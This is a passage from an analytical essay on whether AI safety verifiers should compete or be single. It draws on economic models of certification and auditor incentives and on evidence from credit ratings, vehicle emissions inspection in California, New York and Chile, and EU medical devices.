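If the certifier instead publishes each product's exact value, it earns the most by charging $25. Sellers whose products are worth more than $50 pay the fee, and the others sell without a certificate for $25, the average value of their products. Since half the sellers pay, the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller, about a quarter of what it would earn from the uninformative certificate.

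A competitor can end this by publishing exact values for a $5 fee. The seller of a $90 product then keeps $85 instead of almost nothing. Every seller whose product is worth more than $10 gains by switching, so buyers learn the value of nine products in ten. If the first certifier cuts its fee to match, the sellers of the best products still leave. That lowers the average value of the remaining products, so the sellers of the next best leave too.

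Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. But competition is not the only way to get these results disclosed. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, whereas the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives the exact figure. A law can make a single verifier publish its findings, and a public verifier has no fees to maximise.

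Other economists have reached less favourable conclusions about competition. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. In their model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard than competing certifiers do, though fewer sellers get tested. Fazeli (2019), in *Competition in Certification Markets*, models certifiers that compete on fees and strictness. The leader sets a high standard and its rival sets a minimal one. Buyers who understand the difference may like having both, but in a compulsory scheme the developer of a dangerous model would go to the certifier with the minimal standard.

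The sellers in Lizzeri's model also cannot improve their products, while AI developers can make their models safer. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that publishing information matters more when producers must invest in quality, because it gives them a reason to invest. Albano and Lizzeri's *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* finds that a monopoly certifier in this situation gives buyers noisy signals of quality. So a monopoly may still blur the differences between careful and careless producers, but it has some reason to tell buyers more than the simplest version of the theory implies.

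### Paying auditors for catches or for vigilance

In Lizzeri's model, certifiers always report truthfully. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) instead ask in *Both Eyes Open* what would make private verifiers work carefully. Their model, which the 2024 paper develops further, has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The government pays the auditors but cannot directly see which of them are careful.

In the main example, a careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a careless one never does. Careful work costs more, so a careful auditor earns one unit less than a careless one before any government payment. Companies are racing to market, and one that skips safety works 1.5 times as fast as a safe company but runs a 60% risk of disaster. If an auditor catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. Companies see how careful their auditor is before they decide whether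 to be safe. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the auditor is careful. Over time, auditors and companies copy peers who earn more.

The researchers compare two ways for the government to spend 1.2 units per company. Under a bounty, an auditor gets the money only when it catches an unsafe company. Under what they call a vigilant incentive, every auditor gets the money but loses it if an unsafe company slips past. Putting the example's numbers into their formulas gives these earnings for the auditor:

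| What companies do | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant, careful auditor | Vigilant, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The main result follows from how the companies in the bottom row behave. They act safely when a careful auditor arrives, so the auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. A larger bounty would not help, because the auditor would still catch nobody. Auditors then stop investing in good tests, and companies go back to cutting corners. The vigilant incentive pays an auditor for deterring unsafe work, even when the auditor finds none. The payment has to exceed one unit, the extra cost of being careful.

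The top row shows why the vigilant incentive works imperfectly. If companies are always safe, a careless auditor still gets paid and saves the cost of the work. Some auditors therefore become complacent, and unsafe companies can return. Mixing the two incentives doesn't help either. Bova et al. found that the market broke down when bounties made up 20% of the payments.

If a reputation for catching companies helped auditors win work, it could act as an implicit bounty. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the vigilant incentive, because an IVO can lose its licence when models it verified are later found to fall short. In both cases, somebody has to discover the failures the verifier missed. The model assumes someone will, but a false pass in AI may stay hidden for years.

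The model provides less support for competition than its subject suggests, because its companies do not shop for lenient auditors and its auditors do not compete for clients. Reducing the number of auditors to ten changed nothing, but the researchers suspect that it would lead to fewer careful auditors if the model included competition between them. Reducing the number of AI companies to ten made the vigilant incentive less effective, which is a concern for frontier AI because few companies develop it.

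Bova and his co-authors also compared the market with a government regulator that catches unsafe companies equally often. The government prevented more dangerous behaviour because it never became careless. The market did better overall when risks were uncertain, since auditors gave up in cases where strict checks would have slowed useful work for little benefit. But they also found that excessive regulation matters little when disasters do enough harm to outsiders. Catastrophic AI risks fit that description, so the model favours a government verifier for those risks. This assumes that the government is as good at detecting danger as private auditors, which Hadfield and Clark would dispute.

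### Two markets where strictness paid

Competing verifiers have both failed and succeeded at kosher certification in the United States. In *Kosher* (2013), the legal scholar Timothy Lytton describes widespread fraud in New York's kosher meat trade in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when many rabbis competed to supervise it. An attempt to bring supervision under a single chief rabbi also failed. Today, private agencies with recognisable trademarks certify a large share of packaged food. Food companies choose and pay their agency, yet Lytton considers the system largely reliable.

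One reason is that a core of observant consumers follows the agencies closely. A company that hires an agency they distrust loses the sales it wanted the certificate for. The agencies also depend on one another, because a biscuit certified by one may contain flavourings certified by another. A careless agency endangers the reputation of the others, so they watch it and can refuse ingredients it has certified. Many certifiers also have religious reasons to get the work right.

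Insurance provides a cleaner comparison, because one rating agency had the market largely to itself before another entered. *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) examines what happened when Standard & Poor's began rating insurers that A.M. Best already rated. Standard & Poor's required more financial strength for a similar rating, and the insurers that also sought its rating tended to be stronger than average for their A.M. Best grade. As in the example of the $5 certifier, the better sellers paid to stand out from their group. Standard & Poor's is not always stricter, however. In the market for commercial mortgage securities, it recovered from a blow to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors, according to research that Clark and Hadfield cite.

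In both kosher certification and insurer ratings, companies could use a strict verifier's approval to attract customers. Observant consumers want food that follows the rules, insurance buyers want a company that can still pay claims years later, and both can take their business elsewhere. Poor verification could also be noticed, because kosher agencies examine ingredients certified by other agencies and everyone can see when a highly rated insurer fails. The insurers that went to Standard & Poor's were adding a second rating to the one they already had, so Standard & Poor's did not have to win business by being more lenient than the existing agency.

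A frontier developer's customers have less reason to demand a strict verifier. They may pay more for a model that works reliably and protects their data, but a biological attack carried out with the model's help would mostly harm people who never bought it. A developer that can choose its verifier therefore gains little by choosing the strictest, unless a regulator, insurer or large buyer rewards a strict assessment.

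## What happens when the company being checked chooses its verifier

A developer that can choose its verifier can benefit from verifiers' mistakes, even if none of them is corrupt or lenient. Every verifier sometimes passes a system that it should fail, so a developer that approaches several and keeps the best result is more likely to find one that wrongly passes its system.

### The arithmetic of combined verdicts

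Sah and Stiglitz (1986) pointed out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that an organisation's mistakes depend on how it combines its members' judgments as well as on how good those judgments are. The same is true of verifiers. Suppose three verifiers each have a 10% chance of passing an unsafe system and a 10% chance of failing a safe one, and their mistakes are independent.

Suppose there are three licensed verifiers, and each independently makes the wrong decision about 10% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. If one approval is enough, a developer with an unsafe system can try each verifier in turn until one approves it. All three will refuse 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so the developer gets an approval the other 27.1% of the time. If the law instead required all three to approve, an unsafe system would pass only 0.1% of the time, but a safe system would fail 27.1% of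 the time because one mistaken refusal would block it. Requiring two approvals out of three would make both error rates 2.8%.

| Approvals needed | False pass, independent errors | False fail, independent errors | False pass, half-shared errors | False fail, half-shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, from the only verifier | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% | 18.6% | 5.1% |
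| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 18.6% |

The last two columns assume that in half of all cases the three verifiers rely on the same test or evidence, and so are right or wrong together. This makes shopping less harmful, because a developer refused by one verifier will often get the same answer from the next. It also makes a panel much less useful. When all three must approve, the false-pass rate is about fifty times as high as with independent errors. If the verifiers always erred together, every figure in the table would be 10%, because the second and third assessments would add nothing to the first.

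Hadfield and Clark argue that several verifiers will try different methods. This makes their mistakes more independent, which protects the public if several verdicts count but helps the developer if one favourable verdict is enough.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives a general formula for choosing how many approvals to require, based on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, requiring three approvals instead of two cuts false passes by 2.7 percentage points and raises false fails by 24.3 points. If half of all systems are unsafe, the stricter rule is worthwhile only when a false pass does more than nine times as much harm as a false fail. If only one in ten is unsafe, a false pass has to do more than 81 times as much harm. The harm from a catastrophic false pass could well exceed either threshold. Requiring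 one approval instead of two adds 24.3 points of false passes and removes 2.7 points of false fails. If half of all systems are unsafe, that is worthwhile only when a false fail does more than nine times as much harm as a false pass. If only one in ten is unsafe, it is worthwhile whenever a false fail does more harm than a false pass.

They also calculate that if the verifiers work one after another and stop at the first refusal, an unsafe system in the example needs an average of only 1.11 assessments, and a safe one 2.71. A panel whose members all examine every system always needs three. Reducing the number of assessments would matter in AI, where each thorough one is expensive and exposes confidential material to more people.

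### How credit rating agencies got their position

Credit rating provides the fullest evidence on what happens when the party being checked chooses its checker. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D, for default. Grades of BBB and above are investment grade, and lower ones are speculative, or "junk".

Governments gave these private opinions regulatory weight. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, created an official category for agencies whose ratings it recognised. Seven firms initially had this status, but mergers reduced them to Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, and the SEC admitted no newcomer until 2003, according to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010). *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* (Manns, 2013) describes how many federal and state rules came to treat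 the agencies as gatekeepers. Some funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, and banks and insurers have to hold more capital against lower-rated ones. Borrowers therefore need ratings whether or not investors learn much from them, just as the largest AI developers would need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act.

The company or bank that issues a bond has paid for its rating since the 1970s. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, or about $212,000 on a $500 million bond. The fee is small compared with the interest a better rating can save the issuer.

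An issuer's freedom to choose its rater depends on what it is selling. S&P and Moody's rate essentially every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, even when the issuer doesn't want to pay them. They can do this because listed companies publish detailed accounts. A company therefore can't avoid an unwelcome S&P rating by hiring Fitch instead.

Structured products give the issuer more control. A bank creates one by pooling mortgages or other debts and selling claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The top tranche is paid first, so it may earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans are weak. An agency needs the bank's data to rate such a product. It typically tells the bank what rating it would give, and is paid only if the bank asks it to publish that rating. A dissatisfied bank can go to another agency, and investors may never learn what the first one concluded.

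### How honest ratings become misleading

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone does not explain why ratings became inflated in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) suggest that ratings became inflated because the products being rated became more complex. In their model, each agency makes an honest forecast that is right on average, but the issuer can choose which forecast investors see.

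Suppose a security is worth $100 and three honest agencies estimate its value. The highest of the three estimates will average roughly $101.70 if the agencies typically miss by about $2, and roughly $108.50 if they typically miss by about $10. The agencies are no more biased in the second case, but their estimates are more spread out, so the issuer can choose a higher one. Investors who don't allow for this selection will pay too much.

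Bolton and his co-authors add agencies that may inflate their ratings. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency gets an imperfect signal of its quality, proposes a rating, and earns a fee only if the issuer buys the rating. Giving a bad investment a good rating brings in the fee but damages the agency's reputation if the investment defaults. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take the rating at face value. The trusting investors might be pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out.

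A second agency could help these investors. If each agency's signal is right 90% of the time and both report honestly, an investment with one good rating has a 10% chance of being bad, and one with two good ratings has about a 1% chance. If the agencies disagree, the investment is as likely to be bad as good, but an issuer that publishes only the favourable rating leaves trusting investors believing that the risk is 10%. Careful investors may notice that the second rating is missing and suspect that it was unfavourable.

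Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of conditions, the market works better with one rating agency than with two. When they extend the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depends on its record, one agency is always better. They also find that agencies inflate ratings more for issuers that bring them a lot of business, and more in booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are less likely to expose a bad rating.

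The effect of competition depends on what the customer can do with a second opinion. In earlier work on banks that recommend their own products to investors, the same economists found that competition made the banks more honest, because each was trying to distinguish its products from its rivals'. An issuer, by contrast, can buy ratings from both agencies, or only from the one that gives the better rating.

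In this model, the problem also needs more than one remedy. If issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating, an agency has no immediate reason to inflate it, but an issuer can still hide ratings it dislikes. Preventing that requires publishing every rating an issuer has sought. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision, under which an IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Such a rule would not catch a developer that informally asked several IVOs how they would treat its model and then hired the most encouraging one.

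### What happened when Fitch grew

For many years S&P and Moody's dominated corporate ratings. Fitch was founded in 1913 but stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It then grew, partly through a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000. In the typical industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch's share of ratings grew more. Fitch's average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, road and pipeline transport. They calculated these shares from about 1.1 million bond ratings issued between 1995 and 2006. Their comparison allowed for lasting differences between industries and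 for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rise in the older agencies' ratings equivalent to moving one firm in five up a single step, such as from A− to A. Comparing each firm only with itself over time and allowing for changes in its finances reduced the effect to about one firm in nine. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

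The ratings became less informative as well as higher. Higher ratings alone would do little harm if everyone knew how to adjust for them. Investors demand higher interest on riskier bonds, so an informative rating should help predict a bond's interest rate. The link between ratings and interest rates weakened by about a third as competition went from low (a Fitch share of 13%) to high (31%).

Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In industries and years with low competition, firms that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade. With high competition, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

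These last figures come from a simple comparison based on fewer than 200 defaults. When Becker and Milbourn added accounting data and allowed for differences between years and industries, ratings still lost almost two-thirds of their predictive power as competition rose. The evidence was noticeably weaker in their most demanding test, which allowed the reliability of ratings to vary by year and industry.

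Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's also rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. Fitch did not simply attract the strongest borrowers either, since within an industry, the bonds it rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's, perhaps because firms disappointed by those ratings wanted another opinion.

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely cause is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency could make an extra $300 million from lenient ratings before investors stopped trusting it. Leniency would be unprofitable if the agency would earn $500 million in future profits from honest work, but profitable if a new competitor reduced those future profits to $200 million.

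It is less certain that Fitch caused the change, because it may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen or become less reliable anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch's share followed borrowing, profits or the number of ratings. Accounting data predicted defaults at least as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that those industries were not simply harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn also repeated their test of rating levels using the growth predicted by Fitch's 1995 share. They found larger effects, but warned against relying on the size because the effects varied so much. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the link between Fitch's share and corporate ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* because of the same doubt about cause and effect.

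Ratings of governments also suggest that it matters who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did, even though DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. S&P's entry into insurer ratings also had a better result than Fitch's growth, so knowing only that competition increased isn't enough to predict what will happen to standards.

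The rule for combining ratings can matter as much as the number of agencies. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers' influential bond index classified a bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings, so both had to be investment grade for the bond to qualify. After Lehman admitted Fitch, it used the middle of the three ratings, so two investment-grade ratings were enough. With the 10% error rates used earlier, the old rule gives 1% false passes and 19% false fails, and the new one gives 2.8% of each. A company whose S&P and Moody's ratings fell on either side of the line could now get its bond into the investment-grade index if Fitch rated it investment grade.

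### Shopping and catering before 2008

The worst failures involved structured products, which Becker and Milbourn did not study. One type, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), is backed by a pool of bonds, loans or tranches of other structured products. *Ratings Reform* (Coffee, 2011) cites an estimate that 36% of all CDOs built on US asset-backed securities had defaulted by July 2008.

The agencies' ratings did not reflect the worsening quality of subprime loans, even though the signs were visible. Subprime borrowers already had weak credit histories, and between 2001 and 2006 the share of subprime mortgages made with little or no proof of income rose from 28.5% to 50.8%. The share that were interest-only rose from zero to 22.8% over the same period. Coffee also points out that the agencies, unlike other financial gatekeepers, did not check the facts on which their models relied.

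Banks could have obtained inflated ratings in two ways. They could have shopped for ratings, publishing the most favourable of the agencies' unaltered opinions, or the agencies could have catered to them by loosening their opinions to win the work. An agency may cater to clients even if none ever leaves, because the possibility of losing one is enough.

In 2008 Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, acknowledged that there was "a lot of rating shopping". A bank that shops for ratings will tend to publish only one when the other agencies would rate the product lower, so products with one rating should do worse than products with several. Among structured products generally, tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, and shopping is a less likely explanation for inflated ratings among those.

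Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the reverse pattern in the AAA tranches of CDOs, which shopping alone can't explain. Tranches with ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a rating from only one of them.

Credit rating agencies appear to have inflated ratings to win business from the issuers who chose them, a practice called catering. The agencies used statistical models, but their staff could adjust the results. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that when a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency adjusted its ratings upwards, beyond what its own model supported. These adjustments were associated with later downgrades, which would be unlikely if the agency had made them for a good reason, such as information that its model left out.

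Investors paid extra for CDO tranches with two ratings, presumably because they thought a second opinion made a mistake less likely. It would have if the agencies had erred independently, but catering gave both the same reason to err in the same direction, so the second rating offered little protection. Requiring two verdicts on an AI model could fail in the same way if the developer chose both verifiers and each wanted to be hired again.

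The agencies depended less on particular clients when they mainly rated corporate bonds. Coffee writes that no client then provided more than 1% of their business, since even large companies borrowed only occasionally. In structured finance, a few investment banks constantly brought them new products. In 2007 the six largest underwriters of mortgage-backed securities had just over half the market, and the twelve largest had more than 80%. Each of these banks could plausibly threaten to take a lot of work to another agency. A former managing director at Moody's told a Senate committee that managers there understood they could lose their jobs if the company lost even a little market share.

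Bolton and colleagues cite findings that rating agencies rated large issuers' structured products more favourably, and that issuers were more likely to return to an agency that had given them a good rating early on. An IVO would face similar pressure to favour large clients from its first day if only a handful of developers had to hire one, because losing a single developer might cost it a fifth or a third of its revenue.

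### Was there too little competition?

Some critics draw the opposite lesson from the crisis, arguing that official recognition protected a few agencies from better rivals and guaranteed them customers, which left them little reason to be accurate. They want governments to stop requiring ratings, or to let many more agencies issue them. Manns suggests encouraging the largest agencies to break up, because smaller ones can't otherwise compete. He is also sceptical of government plans to select agencies by performance, since agencies might shape their methods to score well on whatever measure the government chose.

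These critics are right about the barriers to entry, since a new agency can't easily win clients without a record of accurate ratings, or build that record without clients. But the barriers don't explain why some ratings failed much worse than others. The same few agencies dominated both corporate and structured ratings, yet Coffee notes that the serious failures were largely confined to structured products. In that market, issuers had more control over who rated them, and a few issuers provided most of the agencies' work. Coffee accepts that the official status of ratings limited competition, but expects more competition to make ratings inflation worse as long as issuers choose and pay the agencies.

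In *Finishing What Congress Started*, Sibthorpe argues that competition in corporate ratings has weakened since Congress tried to strengthen it in 2006. At the end of 2024, S&P had rated 5,270 of the 5,588 US investment-grade corporate bonds in his sample, and Moody's had rated 5,511. He blames private habits as much as regulation. Under the rules of many investment funds and some important bond indices, including a family of indices that S&P owns, only the largest agencies' ratings count. Sibthorpe is an executive at Morningstar DBRS, a smaller competitor that would gain from changing these rules.

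His figures also show that companies have little opportunity to shop for a lenient rating. Both leading agencies rate nearly every bond in the sample, so a company can't easily replace the stricter one. This arrangement is bad for new agencies and probably raises fees, but it is closer to requiring two verifiers than to letting the company pick one.

Sibthorpe contrasts this with structured finance, where smaller agencies have gained business since the crisis and an issuer can change agencies between deals at almost no cost. He takes this as proof that competition and quality can go together. But he gives no figures on how accurate the newer agencies' ratings have been, and easy switching is what gave banks their influence over the agencies before 2008. More ratings may well help investors who can compare them, but they help much less when the issuer chooses which agencies rate the deal.

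Private ratings, which an agency shares only with the borrower and selected investors, make such comparisons even harder. Sibthorpe concedes that public information about their performance is particularly scarce. Investors may not demand accuracy either. An insurer may need less capital to hold a privately rated loan if the rating is high, so it can share the borrower's interest in a generous rating. Coffee found the same problem with public ratings, where many investors wanted high, stable ratings that let them hold risky, high-yielding securities.

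Coffee and Sibthorpe disagree about competition, but both want regulators to make it easier to compare credit rating agencies' records. Sibthorpe proposes that the SEC publish a table showing how often borrowers with each agency's grades default, as he says regulators in Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union already do. Readers could then see that an agency was lenient if its A-rated borrowers defaulted as often as a competitor's BBB-rated ones. A regulator of AI verifiers could publish the same kind of record only if it had found enough wrongly passed AI systems to compare the verifiers.

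## What vehicle inspection and product testing show about one tester and many

A regulator that suspects a car inspector of leniency can retest the same car, which nobody can do with a bond rating. American states have also tried both one tester and many. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, surveyed state websites and found that 27 states licensed several private firms to test vehicle emissions, 11 ran their own stations, one used both, and one gave a single private company a monopoly.

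The owner of a polluting car is in a similar position to the developer of a dangerous model. A false pass saves the owner the cost of a repair, and other people breathe the exhaust.

### What a failed test cost a garage

In California in the early 1990s, drivers chose which private garage, service station or car dealer inspected their cars. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that inspectors tended to help cars pass, even though these businesses also did repairs and could have failed sound cars to sell unnecessary work.

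Hubbard could measure this because state officials also inspected about 2,500 cars a year, picked at random on the roadside. Among comparable cars, private inspectors' conduct cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. An inspector could warm up the engine to improve the exhaust readings, or be lenient when checking the parts under the bonnet. Inspectors may not account for the whole gap, though, because drivers could prepare their cars for a garage inspection but not for a roadside one.

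The pattern of leniency fits the incentives. Dealers were not lenient with recent models, whose repairs the warranty covered. Chain stores such as Sears failed more cars than independent garages did, and firms with many inspectors failed more than firms with few. An inspector at a large firm gains little when a grateful customer comes back.

Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts*, estimated the size of that benefit. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a firm, on average, about $98 a month in inspection revenue and $47 in profit. An earlier working paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, put the loss to an independent garage at 5.6 inspections a month, so a strict garage lost more business than just the customer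 it had failed.

California's regulators kept garages' failure rates from being published. Those rates would have helped owners of high-polluting cars find the garages most likely to pass them. Default rates, by contrast, show when a rating agency has been too lenient. A regulator that publishes verifiers' records should therefore publish how often their verdicts turned out to be wrong, rather than how often they refused to pass someone.

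Competition between neighbouring garages had a smaller effect. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 New York facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so facilities could not compete on price. On average 93% of cars passed. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

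Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove cause and effect, because facilities may cluster in places where the cars differ in ways the data miss. But several details are hard to explain without leniency:

- Facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as a police department's, did not pass more cars when they had neighbours.
- Competition had almost no effect on cars from 2001 onwards, which were harder to cheat on. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but the car's computer must then repeat its self-checks. The test let older cars have two unfinished checks and newer ones only one.
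- New facilities, which most needed customers, responded to nearby rivals several times as strongly as established ones.

They estimate that vehicles would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no facility had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is about 2% of all failures, far less than the gap Hubbard found between private garages and state officials. But drivers can travel further than 0.2 miles, so even a garage with no rival that close could lose customers to a lenient one.

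### Why the EPA gave garages half credit

By 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had decided that garages made poor testers. That November it required 83 of the more polluted areas in 23 states to adopt stricter inspection programmes. Under the EPA's scoring, according to *Air Pollution* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, a state earned credits for the pollution it expected each part of its programme to prevent. The state got full credit if its stations only tested cars. If they also repaired cars, it got half credit for the tailpipe test and some other checks, unless it had data showing that its programme worked better.

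The EPA worried that a garage might pass a polluting car because the owner was a regular customer or because the garage had repaired the car's emission controls. Its evidence came from special studies, roadside surveys that looked for disabled emission controls, and audits, some of which used undercover cars set up to fail. In May 1994 a federal appeals court upheld the discount, finding "ample evidence" for it.

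Researchers were less sure, and GAO found no clear consensus. In October 1994 the RAND Corporation told a California Senate committee that there was no empirical basis for requiring the state to separate testing from repair. Another Californian study found little difference between the two kinds of programme. The EPA considered the methods behind both conclusions unsound. The lead researcher on a study of Atlanta's mixed network thought it deserved a discount of 35% to 45%.

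Strict testing also doesn't guarantee cleaner air. In one study that GAO reviewed, a test-only programme accounted for 1.3% of the improvement in local air quality, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from newer, cleaner cars.

Many states felt that the discount forced them to use test-only stations. The car dealers' trade association had opposed it since before the EPA adopted it. In November 1995 Congress barred the agency from requiring the test-only programme it preferred, or from automatically discounting a programme because it used garages. According to *Guidance on Interim Approval of I/M Plans* (Oge, 1995), the EPA then had to accept a state's "good faith estimates" of its programme's benefits for up to 18 months, and grant final approval if the data supported them. Oge, who ran the EPA office responsible, suggested that states film inspections, send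 cars with a history of failure to test-only stations, or put contractors' test lanes inside garages.

In August 1994, 19 of the 23 states planned test-only networks. By December 1995 only nine still planned them, partly because the EPA had begun relaxing its other requirements before Congress acted. The agency formally removed the discount in a rule in the Federal Register (2000), though it could still adjust a state's credit case by case. Missouri's environmental department accepted the change because the law required it, but said it still believed that programmes run by garages were prone to inaccuracy and fraud.

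Later evidence supports the EPA's suspicion, although Congress reasonably objected to a single discount for every state, since some would have supervised their garages better than others. Hubbard's estimate that private inspectors halved the failure rate happens to match the discount, though failures and pollution are different measures. A stricter standard also achieves much less if the tester can adjust the result to meet it. Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

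In the American dispute, garages could have been lenient because they also did repairs or because they competed with one another. A state's own stations and single contractors did neither, so comparing them with garages doesn't show which was the cause.

### What a second station did in Chile

Chile's inspection stations may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise, which makes the effect of competition easier to isolate. The government decides how many firms operate in each area. It awards concessions by auction, usually for ten years, and the winning bid becomes the price of an inspection. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied 13 local markets where the government let in more firms between 2015 and 2024. Using more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, they compared results for the same vehicle at the same station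 before and after a new competitor arrived.

The share of these vehicles passing the emissions test rose from about 90% to about 95%, so the existing stations were rejecting about half as many. The overall pass rate, which also reflects checks of brakes, lights and steering, rose by nearly ten percentage points. The increase began about six months before the new station opened, perhaps because the existing stations wanted to be known for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice.

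These stations had good reasons to be honest. State agents made unannounced visits, more than four a month on average, and rotated so they would not become friendly with the staff. The government could also end a firm's concession, and over ten years it ended three for issuing certificates without inspecting the vehicle. Two firms that share a market would both be better off if both stayed strict, since the same number of cars need testing either way and leniency puts the concession at risk. But a firm that expects its rival to be lenient may lose too many customers by staying strict.

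Barahona and colleagues conclude that the first competitor causes most of the harm and later ones add little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had plenty of choice. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where ten firms operate, they found almost no effect.

There is little evidence for that conclusion, because only two of the 13 markets went from one firm to two. Nine went from two to three, and pass rates probably would not have risen so much on average if a third firm made little difference. The study's evidence that competition made stations lenient is stronger than its evidence that one competitor is enough.

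Its evidence on the consequences is mixed. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in markets that gained a competitor, but this estimate has a wide margin of error and comes from only the seven such markets with usable data. The increase faded after two years. Traffic accidents did not increase. Inspections became about six and a half minutes shorter, which could mean better service or less careful work. Stations did not become cleaner or easier to enter.

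Barahona and colleagues estimate that vehicles in Santiago emit 31% more pollution than they would with a single inspection operator. They recommend giving each inspection market to one firm and having firms compete for the concession instead of for drivers. In Chile's auctions, larger contracts attracted more bidders and had lower prices, so a monopoly need not be expensive. Ireland already has a single national operator, and Portugal gives each area to one firm.

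That estimate assumes a monopoly station's verdicts are correct, and nobody re-inspected the cars to check. Some indirect evidence supports the assumption. Vehicles that a monopoly station rejected were ten percentage points more likely to pass the following year, as one would expect if their owners had made real repairs. A monopoly station that cannot sell repairs also gains little by rejecting a sound car.

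A government could also keep several firms but assign each driver to one, and tax those who switch. This would remove most of the firms' reason to be lenient, which suggests that the problem comes from letting drivers choose rather than from having more than one firm. Chilean officials warned that restricting drivers' choice might be unconstitutional without a clear public benefit.

### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

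High-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and artificial hips, also allow a comparison between one verifier and many. In the United States, they need permission from a single public regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the European Union, the manufacturer picks and pays a notified body, usually a private organisation, that a national government has designated to check products. Its certificate is valid throughout the EU. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies.

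The best-known failure of the European system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Surgeons put the company's implants into several hundred thousand women around the world before the French authorities stopped sales in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system and audited its factory repeatedly. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the industrial silicone from them.

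This was a false pass by a verifier that its client had chosen and paid, but it is weak evidence that competition was to blame. The manufacturer deliberately deceived TÜV Rheinland, and European rules did not clearly require the checks that would have exposed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. A single verifier that announced its visits and looked mainly at paperwork could have been fooled too. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years.

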